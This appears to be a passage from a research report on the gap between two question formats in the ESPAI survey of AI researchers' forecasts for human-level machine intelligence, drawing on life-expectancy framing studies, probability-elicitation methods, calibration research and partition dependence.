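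The closer the two definitions are, the stranger this gap is. ESPAI's HLMI covers *every* task, which makes the gap puzzling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the gap as a framing effect, but it quotes a different definition of HLMI, under which AI need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". If ESPAI had used that definition, a long wait between HLMI and FAOL would be unsurprising, since matching a typical worker in most professions is much easier than beating human workers in all of them.

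The HLMI question's assumption that science continues without major disruption probably can't explain much of the gap. At 40 years, the fixed-probabilities medians are 10% for FAOL and at least 50% for HLMI. If the typical respondent regarded the two milestones as the same event and disruption explained the whole difference, they would have to think a major disruption at least 80% likely within those 40 years. A 20% chance of avoiding disruption, multiplied by a 50% chance of HLMI, already gives 10%.

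The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. FAOL respondents were first asked when four particular jobs would become automatable, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last and estimate its date. Someone who has just given a distant date for the hardest job they can think of can hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. HLMI respondents had no such prompt and could easily answer about "every task" without thinking of the hardest one. AI Impacts could test this explanation by leaving out the job questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

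Grace and colleagues also suggest, based on testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last give this idea little support. The largest category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), management (49), and the arts, sports and media (39). Some healthcare work is physical, especially surgery, but most of these jobs are not primarily manual.

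Or respondents may have answered a question about adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they may expect humans to keep AI out of at least one job, or expect that some human will still be able to do useful work. This would fit the very late FAOL dates that some respondents gave. At least 15% of the fixed-probabilities half put the 90% date 500 years or more ahead. Under ESPAI's definition, a law that reserves a job for humans should not delay FAOL. But people probably find it easier to imagine a protected job than a protected task, and a respondent thinking of a judge or a priest may not separate what machines could do from what people would let them do.

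## Why would the same person give different dates to the two questions?

Any explanation has to fit the 2023 respondents' answers about HLMI. Drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians gives HLMI about a 23% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. The fixed-years medians for the same horizons were 10%, 30% and 50%. The half of respondents asked about fixed years therefore had a lower median at every horizon, including the nearest.

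AI Impacts does not explain this pattern. The five possible explanations below come from research on other subjects, mostly on how long people expect to live. No surveyor has tested them on AI dates, so here they are conjectures. ESPAI's data can still be evidence for or against them, because each would produce a different pattern of answers.

### Anchoring on the numbers in the question

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. In the crudest case, respondents would copy the number, answering 10% when asked about "within 10 years". The median answer for HLMI at 10 years was indeed 10%, but for FAOL the medians at 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 2% and 10%.

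A respondent could also take the list of years as a hint about what range to consider, and give the nearest year a low probability and the farthest a high one, whatever the years are. If so, the probability given for 20 years should depend on the other years listed. AI Impacts has not varied the list for HLMI within a round, so we can't tell from its data whether this happens.

A third possibility is that people anchor on their own first answer. Someone who first gives a low probability for 10 years may then raise it too little for 20 and 40 years. Someone who first gives a near date for 10% may then move too little for 50% and 90%. Both errors would push the two halves apart in the direction that ESPAI found. But anchoring of this kind can't be the only cause of the gap, because the halves already differ in their first answers, with 10% reached after 5 years in one half and after 10 in the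 other.

Surveys of life expectancy give mixed support for anchoring. In *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016) asked Dutch adults for their chances of living to a series of ages. People in their fifties started with age 60 and people in their sixties with age 70. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the first age, and their curves were very similar but ten years apart. This might be anchoring on the first answer, but people who have already reached their sixties also have good reason to expect to die at a later age.

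Payne, Sagara and colleagues tested this more directly in *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (2013) by starting the questions at age 55 for some people in one sample and at 65 or 75 for others. The starting age made no difference, according to the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022), a summary of the research for financial advisers.

### Answers that drift towards 50%

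Some people answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) cites the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey in which 23% of those who answered in 2006 gave exactly 50% as their chance of living to 75. When interviewers followed up, only 37% of that group said they thought they were as likely to die before 75 as after it. In the Dutch survey, 19 people gave 50% for all five ages from 60 to 100.

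If ESPAI respondents do the same, their fixed-years answers should be too high when they believe the chance is below 50% and too low when they believe it is above. The 40-year answers fit this, since the fixed-years median was 50% and the other half's dates imply 77%. The 10-year answers do not fit. The other half's dates imply 23%, which a pull towards 50% would raise, but the fixed-years median was 10%. At 20 years the other half's dates imply 50%, so there should be no effect, yet the fixed-years median was 30%. For FAOL, the medians are so low that a pull towards 50% would have made the fixed-years forecasts look earlier than the other half's, but they looked later.

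A drift towards 50% could explain part of the gap at long horizons, but not the rest. If the fixed-years answers are closer to what people really believe, something else must make the fixed-probabilities dates too early, because respondents to that question never write a probability that could drift.

Rounding small chances down to zero has the opposite effect. At least half of the fixed-years respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, and some of them probably meant only that it was very unlikely. Such rounding could lower the answers at short horizons, but it would not turn a 50% answer into 30%.

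### Too little adjustment for the length of the period

The chance that something happens within ten years is usually much larger than the chance that it happens within one, but people's answers often rise far less than they should. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports on a survey of older people in India, in which about 205 respondents gave the chance that they would die within one, five and ten years. Converted into chances of survival, their answers averaged 64%, 58% and 50%. The median answer was the same for one year as for five.

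These averages can't all be reasonable. A 36% risk of dying every year would leave about 1% of people alive after ten years, but a 50% chance of surviving ten years corresponds to a steady risk of about 7% a year. Respondents gave similar answers for an imaginary person (62%, 60% and 51%), so unease about their own death is unlikely to be the whole reason.

American answers are also too flat compared with official life tables. *YOLO Mortality Beliefs and Household Finance Puzzles*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that young people understate their chance of surviving the next few years by up to 7 percentage points, while people past retirement age overstate their chance of reaching extreme old age by up to 10. But a drift in answers towards 50% would produce the same errors, so we can't tell the two causes apart from these figures.

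For AI, this would mean that a fixed-years respondent has one general sense of how likely HLMI is and adjusts it too little for each horizon. The expected pattern depends on the period people have in mind. If it is roughly the next 20 years, their answers should be too high at 10 years and too low at 40, and the two halves' curves should cross, but they don't. If it is the next few years, all three answers should be too low, by more at each longer horizon. This fits the shortfalls in ESPAI, which are about 13, 20 and 27 percentage points.

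The size of the adjustment fits less well. ESPAI's fixed-years respondents raised their median from 10% to 50% as the horizon went from 10 years to 40, which is nothing like the Indian pattern. In both halves, reaching 50% takes four times as long as reaching 10%. If the fixed-years half were adjusting much too little for time, that multiple should be larger for them. The medians are round numbers and can't settle such a fine point, but they look more like a curve stretched in time than a flattened one.

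### Taking arrival for granted

Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely have to write some number of years. A few typed enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never", but most gave ordinary dates, and some of these respondents may have answered as if HLMI were certain to arrive eventually. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year can make it as low as they like to allow for HLMI never arriving.

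Ruth, for example, puts 15% on HLMI never arriving. If she takes arrival for granted, her answer for 10% changes only slightly, from 2 years to 1.7, while her answer for 50% changes from 10.8 years to 8.4 and her answer for 90% changes from never to 40 years.

Forecasters who assume that HLMI will arrive are in effect dividing their probability for each horizon by the chance that it ever arrives. This allows a rough check on ESPAI. Suppose the typical respondent puts 37% on "never", and the fixed-probabilities half ignores that possibility. Multiplying that half's implied 23%, 50% and 77% by 0.63 gives about 15%, 32% and 48%. These are fairly close to the fixed-years medians of 10%, 30% and 50%, especially if respondents rounded their answers.

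No other explanation fits the HLMI medians as well with so few assumptions, but this one works only if researchers put more than a third on "never". The answers about retail sales work make it harder to accept. Adamczewski shows that in the fixed-years half, the median probability that AI would be able to do that job by 2073 was 90%, and more than a quarter of respondents gave 100%. The median respondent therefore had at most 10% left for "never", so taking arrival for granted would raise their 50% chance for 2043 to 56% at most. Yet in the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier. A quarter of the fixed-years half gave 30% or less for 2043, and taking arrival for granted would raise their answers to 50% only if they each put at least 40% on "never".

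### Which reasons come to mind

Perhaps respondents have no settled belief about the date and work out an answer only when asked, so the wording influences which considerations they think of. In one version of this idea, which psychologists call query theory, people answer a hard question by asking themselves a series of smaller ones. A survey that draws attention to one outcome would then lead them to look mainly for reasons it would happen.

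It is easy to come up with a similar explanation for AI. Someone considering whether machines could do every task within ten years may think of obstacles and of how short ten years is. Someone who has to name a year may instead imagine the steps that lead to HLMI and estimate how long they take. The half asked about fixed years would then give later dates, as they did in ESPAI.

The opposite explanation is just as easy to construct. A respondent who estimates the chance of arrival may think of reasons for arrival and give too high a probability. Until somebody records what respondents think about, this explanation can fit a gap in either direction. Researchers have recorded this for questions about life expectancy.

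### Living to 85 or dying by 85

Payne and colleagues ran three studies with about 2,300 people in total. Half of each sample gave the chance that they would live to a certain age or beyond, and the other half gave the chance that they would die at that age or younger. One chance should be 100% minus the other. (Strictly, someone who dies at exactly 85 counts under both wordings, but that is a small overlap.) The answers for age 85 were:

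| Study | Average chance of living to 85 | Average chance of dying by 85 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1,444 people aged 18 to 83) | 55% | 68% | 123% |
| 2 (514 people aged 45 to 65) | 52% | 70% | 122% |
| 3 (with a list of thoughts) | 57% | 67% | 124% |

The researchers estimated each person's life expectancy by fitting a curve to their answers and finding the age at which the chance of having died reaches 50%. Life expectancy was 7.4 to 9.2 years shorter with the die-by wording, or 8.6 years on average. People who were better with numbers did not give significantly different estimates.

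In the third study, participants wrote down their thoughts as they considered age 85. They then marked each thought as about living, dying or neither, and as positive, negative or neutral. People who had the live-to wording listed more thoughts about living and fewer about dying, according to *Life Expectancy Predictions*, a note from the study's funder, the Russell Sage Foundation. They also had more positive thoughts about being alive at 85, and people who had more of these thoughts gave themselves a better chance of reaching that age. This supports query theory, although the Alliance for Lifetime Income notes that other factors may also contribute.

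The experiment differs from ESPAI in an important way, though it is often the first parallel that comes to mind. Both of its wordings give participants an age and ask for a probability, so both are what this report calls fixed-years questions. None of the three studies gave participants a probability and asked for an age. The experiment compares questions about an event with questions about its absence, whereas ESPAI asks only about the event.

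The result also implies the opposite of what ESPAI found. The totals above 120% mean that people give too much probability to whichever outcome the survey names. ESPAI's fixed-years form names arrival, so the same tendency should raise the probabilities and bring the dates forward, but the fixed-years dates are the later ones. If the tendency carries over to AI, it narrows the gap, and whatever causes the gap must be strong enough to outweigh it.

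### People who gave both chances and ages

A closer parallel is a survey of about 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and Australia. In *Family, friends and framing*, Teppa, Thorp and Bateman (2015) asked every respondent to rate their chances of survival to 75, 80 and so on up to 100, on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents then named three ages: one they were 90% sure of outliving, one they were equally likely to die before or after, and one by which they were 90% sure to have died. This second task is very close to ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form. Half the sample saw all the questions worded in terms of living to an age, and the other half saw them worded in terms of dying by an age.

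The wording had a large effect on the chances people gave. Australians rated their chance of reaching 85 at 6.0 out of 10 with the live-to wording and 3.5 with the die-by wording, and the Dutch rated theirs at 5.2 and 3.8. The wording had much less effect on the ages people gave. The median age Australians named was on average 1.9 years lower with the die-by wording, and there was no significant difference among the Dutch.

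The published averages also allow a rough comparison between the two forms. This table shows the age at which the chance of survival falls to 5 in 10, estimated by drawing straight lines between the average ratings.

| Country and wording | Age implied by the chances | Average median age that people named | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, live-to | 85.6 | 78.3 | 7 years |
| Netherlands, die-by | 80.0 | 78.1 | 2 years |
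| Australia, live-to | 89.5 | 74.1 | 15 years |
| Australia, die-by | 76.6 | 72.2 | 4 years |

All four groups put death later when they gave chances for fixed ages than when they named an age for a fixed chance. ESPAI's gap runs in the same direction, although this subject has nothing to do with AI. The gap here is smaller with die-by wording, which matches ESPAI more closely because it names the event. The comparison is crude because a few very low ages could pull down an average, and because everyone gave the chances before the ages.

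Rappange and colleagues avoid the problem with averages by comparing each person's answers to the two forms of question. Their 737 respondents first answered "What age do you expect to reach yourself?" and then gave their chances of living to fixed ages. Those chances implied a median age of death of 83.6 on average, 3.4 years later than the 80.2 that people had named. Individual differences ranged from 32 years in one direction to 40 in the other. Some of the 3.4 years may come from the wording, because the survey asked only about living to an age rather than dying by it.

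Comerford and Robinson found the opposite when people gave a single age. Their first study, with a final sample of 417 people, assigned each person to one of four wordings. Two asked for the chances of living to, or dying by, ages 65, 75, 85 and 95, as in Payne and colleagues' work. The other two were "I expect to live to age ____" and "I expect to die by age ____". The "die by" wording lowered estimated life expectancy by six or seven years when people gave chances, much as before, but raised it by three years when they gave a single age. A second study on a representative British sample repeated the single-age result, with averages of 83.5 for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to".

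When the question was about dying by a certain age, the answers of people who gave chances implied a life expectancy nine years shorter than the answers of people who named an age. Giving chances corresponds to ESPAI's fixed-years format, so here fixed years produced the earlier date. Asking for chances instead of dates does not always shift the answer in the same direction.

The two researchers say they can't explain why the effect of the wording reverses. A reviewer suggested that "live to" leads people to pick out the ages they consider plausible, while "die by" leads them to rule out the implausible ones. People would then keep doubtful ages at the top of the range when answering "die by" but not "live to". The lack of a stated probability may also matter, because these respondents could have taken "I expect to die by" to mean an age they were quite sure not to outlive. Teppa and colleagues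 tied the age to an even chance, and the reversal did not appear. If the missing probability explains the reversal, the Stirling result is more relevant to single-date questions than to ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form.

Comerford and Robinson found signs that people misreport percentages. Twenty-eight people gave themselves a better chance of being alive at some older age than at a younger one, and 24 of them had been given the die-by wording. Of the 21 people under 65 who were certain of reaching 65, 18 had been given the live-to wording, so people seem readier to write "100%" for living than "0%" for dying. There was little sign that giving percentages tired people, since those who gave them were no more likely to abandon the survey.

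### Experiments that would separate the causes

AI Impacts could test most of the candidate explanations by adding more randomly assigned groups. With as many HLMI respondents as in 2023, it could form five groups of 340. Between two groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four percentage points in the share who think HLMI more likely than not by a given year, so the survey could detect a difference of ten.

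| Change to the survey | Candidate cause | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some respondents get 5, 10 and 20 years, others 20, 40 and 80 | Anchoring | The two groups give different probabilities for 20 years |
| Anyone who answers 50% gets a follow-up about what they meant | Drift towards 50% | Many say that they had no idea |
| Each respondent gets only one horizon | Too little adjustment for time | Probabilities rise less from 10 to 40 years than when one person sees all three |
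| Everyone first gives the chance that HLMI ever arrives, and can answer "never" to any date question | Taking arrival for granted | The gap shrinks, mostly at 90% |
| Some respondents give the chance that HLMI has *not* arrived within 10, 20 and 40 years | Reasons that come to mind | The chances of arrival and non-arrival add up to more than 100% |

Asking forecasters how likely it is that advanced AI will not arrive within 20 years would be particularly informative. The fixed-years median for arrival within 20 years was 30%, so consistent respondents should give about 70% for non-arrival. If they overshoot by as much as people do for life expectancy, they would give about 93%, which leaves 7% for arrival. The two fixed-years wordings would then differ by about as much as the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms do now. If the arrival and non-arrival answers add up to 100%, asking about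 arrival rather than non-arrival probably has little effect on the fixed-years answers, though reasons could still come to mind differently when people name a date.

A surveyor could ask respondents to both of ESPAI's forms to list their thoughts, as Payne and colleagues did, and to mark each thought as a reason to expect HLMI sooner or later. If the explanation about obstacles and steps is right, the fixed-years half should list more reasons for "later" than the other half. Similar lists in both halves would be evidence against it.

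How the date is written may also matter. Faro, Tetik and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, report that a stretch of life feels shorter when described as "34 more years" than as "until the age of 84". If the same holds for AI, respondents should give a lower probability that HLMI will arrive "within 20 years" than that it will arrive by the calendar year 20 years away, because the time available seems shorter.

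Researchers could ask another group whether HLMI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, yes or no. This question sets a fixed horizon but doesn't require a percentage. In 2023, at least half of the respondents given fixed probabilities gave answers that implied a yes, compared with fewer than half of those given fixed years. If the yes-or-no group answers like the fixed-probabilities group, the difference probably comes from how people turn a judgement into a percentage. If it answers like the fixed-years group, percentages are not the cause, and the difference more likely comes from considering a set deadline instead of choosing a date.

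## What has research outside AI found about asking for probabilities or for quantiles?

Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by putting probabilities on what might happen, have compared the two forms of question since the 1970s. They can ask an engineer for the chance that a plant will cost less than $50 million, or for the cost that the plant has an even chance of staying below. Psychologists have run similar comparisons on quantities they can look up, such as a country's population. This lets them check each form's answers against the truth, which nobody can yet do for HLMI.

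A forecaster's distribution can be wrong in location or in width. Ruth's curve has the wrong location if all of it lies ten years too early, and it is too narrow if it is centred in the right place but she is surer of the date than her knowledge justifies. Most of the research outside AI is about width, whereas the ESPAI gap is mainly in location, because the fixed-years half gave later dates at every level we can compare.

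### Bisection, the wheel and the interview

Successive bisection is a simple way to collect quantiles. The interviewer asks Ruth for a date that divides her probability in half, and she names October 2037, her median. He then asks her to suppose that HLMI arrives before then and to divide that period into two equally likely parts. She names May 2031, her 25% quantile. The other half of her probability covers both later arrival and no arrival, and she divides it at the end of 2060, her 75% quantile. In the next round she can name May 2029 for 12.5% but has no date for 87.5%, because her probability of arrival never rises above 85%.

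Ruth only has to judge whether two possibilities are equally likely, without putting a number on her uncertainty. But each answer depends on the one before, so if she places her median too early, the date she picks to divide the period before it will be too early as well.

The probability wheel is a disc with a pointer and two coloured sectors, say orange and blue, whose sizes the interviewer can change. To find Ruth's probability that HLMI will arrive by the end of 2036, he offers her two imaginary bets with the same prize. One pays if HLMI arrives by then, and the other pays if the pointer stops on orange. When orange covers 30% of the wheel, she prefers to bet on HLMI, and when it covers 60%, she prefers the wheel. He adjusts the sector until she doesn't care which bet she gets. This happens when orange covers 47.5% of the wheel, so her probability is 47.5%.

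The interviewer can also keep orange at 25% of the wheel and move the date until Ruth is indifferent, which gives him her 25% quantile.

Using the method for AI dates raises a problem that doesn't arise for tomorrow's temperature. HLMI might change what money is worth, so Ruth could prefer the wheel even if she thinks HLMI is the more likely of the two events.

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute used such techniques in interviews with experts. The interviewer begins with the expert's motives, since a manager may bias a sales forecast that will later serve as a target. The two then define the quantity so precisely that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking what they meant. Next, the interviewer explores what the expert is relying on, such as an official plan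 or a recent case, to expose biases before the expert gives any numbers.

The interviewer collects probabilities only after that. He asks for extreme values first and has the expert imagine how the outcome could fall outside them, because an expert who starts from a best guess may stay too close to it. He then uses the wheel to ask about scattered values and plots the answers where the expert can't see them. At the end, he can use bisection as a check, and they look at the curve together so the expert can revise it. Matheson and Stael von Holstein (1978) later wrote a *Probability Encoding Manual* for the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American military's research agency.

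An ESPAI respondent gets a written definition but none of this help. Interviewing thousands of researchers this way would take far too long, but a surveyor could interview a few dozen people from each half. If the gap shrank, that would suggest many of the original answers were hasty.

### When students name percentages or give odds

In *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions* (1977), Fujii, Seaver and Edwards report an experiment that concerns both width and location. They gave 66 psychology undergraduates questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of California's population that lived in Los Angeles County in 1970.

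Some of the students worked with fixed probabilities. For each question they named five percentages, which served as their 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% quantiles. The others worked with fixed values. For each question they saw five percentages, said whether the true figure was more likely to be above or below each one, and gave the odds. One of the five was the true figure and the other four were random.

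To check whether estimates were centered too high or too low, the researchers wrote every question in two versions. For example, some students estimated the share of Californians who lived in the county, and others estimated the share who lived elsewhere. The two median answers should add up to 100%. On one question, the students who were given fixed probabilities had medians of 51% and 32%, which total only 83%, so at least one was too low.

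| Measure | Ideal result | Fixed probabilities | Fixed values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True figures outside the 1% and 99% quantiles | 2% | 33% | 4% to 6% |
| True figures between the 25% and 75% quantiles | 50% | 35% | 26% to 32% |
| Questions with estimates consistently too low | few | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Questions with estimates consistently too high | few | 0 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Average shortfall of the paired medians from 100% | 0 points | 8.0 points | 4.3 points |

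The top two rows concern the width of the students' distributions. When students gave values for fixed probabilities, a third of the true figures fell in ranges to which they had assigned a 2% chance. When they gave probabilities for fixed values, the true figures fell in such unlikely ranges only slightly more often than they should have.

Fujii and colleagues suggest that both groups avoided extreme answers. That habit would make the students who gave quantiles look overconfident and the students with fixed values look well calibrated, even if neither group had a better sense of its own ignorance. A student who is reluctant to write 3% or 97% will put the outer quantiles too close together, and the truth will often fall outside them. A student who is reluctant to write odds of 99 to 1 will rarely be scored as surprised, because only odds that long count as a surprise.

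The second row supports this suspicion, because the students who gave odds did slightly worse there. They tended to avoid odds between 1:1 and 2:1, so they often gave odds longer than 3:1 on the wrong side of the truth, or on a figure that was itself correct. The study that prompted this one, by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (first circulated in 1975 and published in 1978), also found fewer surprises with fixed values, but about half of the true figures fell between the quartiles with either form. According to Fujii and colleagues, the share was too high when people stated probabilities instead of odds, which means their distributions were too wide in the middle. Fixed values therefore did better in the tails in both studies, but not in the middle.

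A probability curve can also seem too narrow when it is actually in the wrong place. Both groups in the 1977 experiment gave estimates too close to 50%, overestimating small percentages and underestimating large ones. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 60% of cases were surprises when the true figure was within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with about 30% when it was between 40% and 60%. Much of the apparent overconfidence about extreme figures therefore came from misplaced curves. However, the 30% rate for figures near the middle is still far above 2%, and a pull towards 50% can't explain it.

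The bottom three rows are more relevant to ESPAI. Students who named percentages themselves tended to answer too low, a tendency that was much weaker among students who judged percentages they were given. Similarly, ESPAI respondents who name a number of years give a lower number than the probabilities from the other half of respondents imply. The same was true of Dutch and Australian respondents who named ages of death.

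The effect here is much smaller than in ESPAI, however, where the dates differ by a factor of two. A shortfall of 8.0 points across two paired questions is about 4 points per question, compared with about 2 points for fixed values. The true answers to each pair average 50%, so the form of the question shifted the typical estimate by about 4% of its size. A scale without an upper limit may leave more room for such an error than one that ends at 100%, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more.

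Abbas and colleagues compared the two forms more directly in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008). One method kept the probability fixed, shown as sectors of a wheel, and participants compared it with different values of the uncertain quantity. The other kept the value fixed and used participants' comparisons to find its cumulative probability. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. The answers more often formed a cumulative curve that never fell, and the estimated quantiles were more accurate and more precise. This method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

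### Why people's own intervals are too narrow

An interval consists of two quantiles, so the research on intervals also bears on fixed-probabilities questions. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 98% of true values should fall inside their 98% intervals, and the same should hold at every other level. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments and found that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside the 98% intervals. Fujii and colleagues cite a Harvard study in which Alpert and Raiffa found that 42.6% of true values fell outside MBA students' 98% intervals.

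The same people can look much less overconfident when asked for a probability instead of an interval. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) compared questions such as "What is the probability that the population of Burma exceeds 75 million?" with requests for an interval, and found much more overconfidence in the intervals. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) point out in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that this comparison was flawed, because the probability question concerned only one tail of the distribution while the interval involved both.

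Hansson and colleagues removed this difference with 40 Swedish students. Twenty of them each produced 120 intervals for the populations of countries, 40 at each of three levels of certainty (50%, 75% and 100%). Each of the other twenty saw the intervals from one member of the first group and gave the probability that each interval contained the true population.

Both groups dealt with the same intervals, so the same share contained the truth and only the probabilities could differ. The students who judged the intervals overestimated the chance that they contained the truth by about 10 percentage points, and the students who had produced them were significantly more overconfident. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the students who had produced the original intervals. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004),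 Winman, Hansson and Juslin report two further experiments in which judging the intervals instead of producing them almost eliminated the overconfidence.

Their explanation is that people remember a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all cases. Suppose a student remembers the populations of three Asian countries and has to give an interval that is certain to contain Burma's. She uses the smallest and largest of the three as its ends. If Burma is a typical Asian country, its population is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It falls outside her interval if it ranks first or fourth, so her "100%" interval contains it only half the time.

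Suppose another student has to judge an interval that contains half of all Asian countries. He also remembers three countries at random and reports the share that falls inside the interval. He answers 0% or 100% with a probability of about one in eight each, and 33% or 67% with about three in eight each. On average he answers 50%, which is correct.

Both students use their memories in the same way, but a small sample distorts an interval more than a probability. Three remembered cases usually span less than the full range and may be untypically large or small, so the interval is usually too narrow and may sit too high or too low. A statistician would widen it to allow for this, but the student doesn't. A probability based on the share of remembered cases needs no such correction because its errors cancel out on average.

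Hansson and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 188 real countries. With three remembered countries from the same continent, the 100% intervals contained the true figure about half the time, as expected from the ranking argument. In their worked example with four remembered cases and a bell-shaped distribution, a 50% interval contains 39% of true values if it is centred correctly, and 34% once the calculation allows for a misplaced centre.

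There are reasons to be cautious about this account. The simulation predicted almost no overconfidence when people judge intervals, but the students still overestimated by 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the students who produced an interval and those who judged it may have remembered some of the same countries. If they had remembered exactly the same ones, the form of the question would have made no difference. This explanation is plausible, but it lets the account fit any result from a large difference to none, depending on how much their memories overlapped, which the experiment didn't measure.

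Judging also gives the right answer only on average. The student in the example answers 0% or 100% a quarter of the time when the true chance is 50%. These errors cancel out when averaged over many students, but they still affect anyone who relies on a single expert.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve memory, is that people may give narrow intervals because wide ones seem useless. "Between one million and a billion" is a safe answer about Burma, but it seems uninformative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* notes that most such studies don't give participants an incentive to report the interval they believe in. Paying for every interval that contains the truth wouldn't solve this, because participants would do best by making every interval enormous.

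The sampling account can't by itself explain the ESPAI gap, even if it explains the width of intervals. A researcher who bases her forecast on three imagined routes to HLMI, taking 10, 25 and 60 years, would name 25 years as the date for 50% and give a one-in-three chance of arrival within 20 years. Both answers put HLMI at less than even odds within 20 years. The answers would agree in this way for any three cases, because both come from the same list. If the two halves of the survey sample think of similar cases, there should be no gap between their answers.

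The account could still help if the form of the question changed which cases people think of. But that is the earlier conjecture about the reasons that come to mind, which would need its own evidence.

### From almanac questions to AI dates

Like trivia questions about populations, forecasts of real uncertain quantities produce narrow intervals, according to several studies cited in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. Some data on weather forecasters suggest an exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity. But weather forecasters do find out the next day whether they were right, which AI researchers have never been able to do with HLMI forecasts.

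ESPAI's fixed-probabilities answers may well be too close together, since the 10% and 90% dates are outer quantiles of the kind that Fujii's students placed badly. But there is no reliable factor for widening them. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, the psychologist Jon Baron says that the problem is psychological and that no mathematical fix will work consistently.

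Overly narrow distributions can't explain the gap between the two halves either. If the fixed-probabilities half had only placed its dates too close to the median, the two halves' curves would cross at the median, and they don't. The result most relevant to ESPAI is therefore that Fujii's students had a modest tendency to name numbers that were too low.

Even that result may not carry over fully to AI dates. Students already know that a percentage lies between 0 and 100, so they learn almost nothing from a list of values spread over that range. Nobody knows the range for HLMI, so forecasters may take the listed values as a hint. The advantage that the fixed-values form showed in experiments could therefore be smaller for AI dates, or disappear.

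Almanac questions, such as the population of Burma, also have settled meanings, but two researchers who read "every task" may picture different machines. Stanford's interviewers would have tried to settle what the question meant before collecting any probabilities. If the two forms of the question lead people to imagine different milestones, part of the gap between their answers comes from that difference rather than from different beliefs about dates.

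HLMI can arrive only once, but measuring calibration takes many quantities. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experiment with many people and only a few items can go badly wrong if those items happen to be misleading. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2043, 20 years after the 2023 round. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then, and the median fixed-years respondent gave it 30%. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so its arrival would favour the fixed-probabilities group only slightly.

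## What happens when forecasters give a probability for each year or period?

An interval question lists periods that together cover the whole future, and the forecaster divides 100% among them. The last option must be something like "after 2100 or never", because otherwise a forecaster who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive couldn't reach 100%. Adding up the answers for eight periods gives seven points on the cumulative curve, whereas each ESPAI respondent gave three.

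### Two forecasters with the same three answers

Omar, a second invented forecaster, thinks that either today's methods will lead to HLMI within a few years or researchers will need a new idea, which he expects to take until the 2040s. Here are his answers next to Ruth's.

| Period | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 20% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 25.5% |
| 2033–2036 | 12.5% | 2% |
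| 2037–2040 | 12.5% | 2% |
| 2041–2046 | 4.5% | 15% |
| 2047–2066 | 12% | 12% |
| 2067–2100 | 8.5% | 20% |
| After 2100 or never | 15% | 3.5% |

If a survey asked both forecasters for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, both would answer 47.5%, 64.5% and 76.5%. An analyst with only those answers would draw the same curve for both. A gamma curve, like the ones Grace and colleagues fit, would have a single peak and miss Omar's second peak, in the 2040s.

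Ruth's median is October 2037 and Omar's is March 2041, more than three years later. If 2032 ended without HLMI, Ruth would give it a 19% chance of arriving in the next four years, and Omar would give it less than 4%. Someone planning for Ruth's forecast would have to stay on alert through those years, but under Omar's they could use the time to prepare for the 2040s.

Ruth and Omar both give a 23.5% chance that HLMI will not arrive by the end of 2066, but Ruth puts most of that on HLMI never arriving, while Omar puts most of it on arrival before 2100.

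### Splitting a period raises its total

The main weakness of interval questions is that the answers depend on how the surveyor divides up time. Psychologists call this partition dependence, and Fox and Clemen (2005) documented it in the probabilities that decision analysts collect.

When someone doesn't know which of several possibilities will come true, the natural starting point is to give each an equal probability. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* cites evidence from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) that people's judgements typically lean towards this equal split. The wording alone can change how many possibilities people consider. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of that 2003 work, uses the hottest day of the week as an example. Someone who asks whether Sunday will be the hottest day is considering two possibilities, yes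 or no, and may start near 1/2. If she compares Sunday with each of the other six days, she is considering seven and may start near 1/7.

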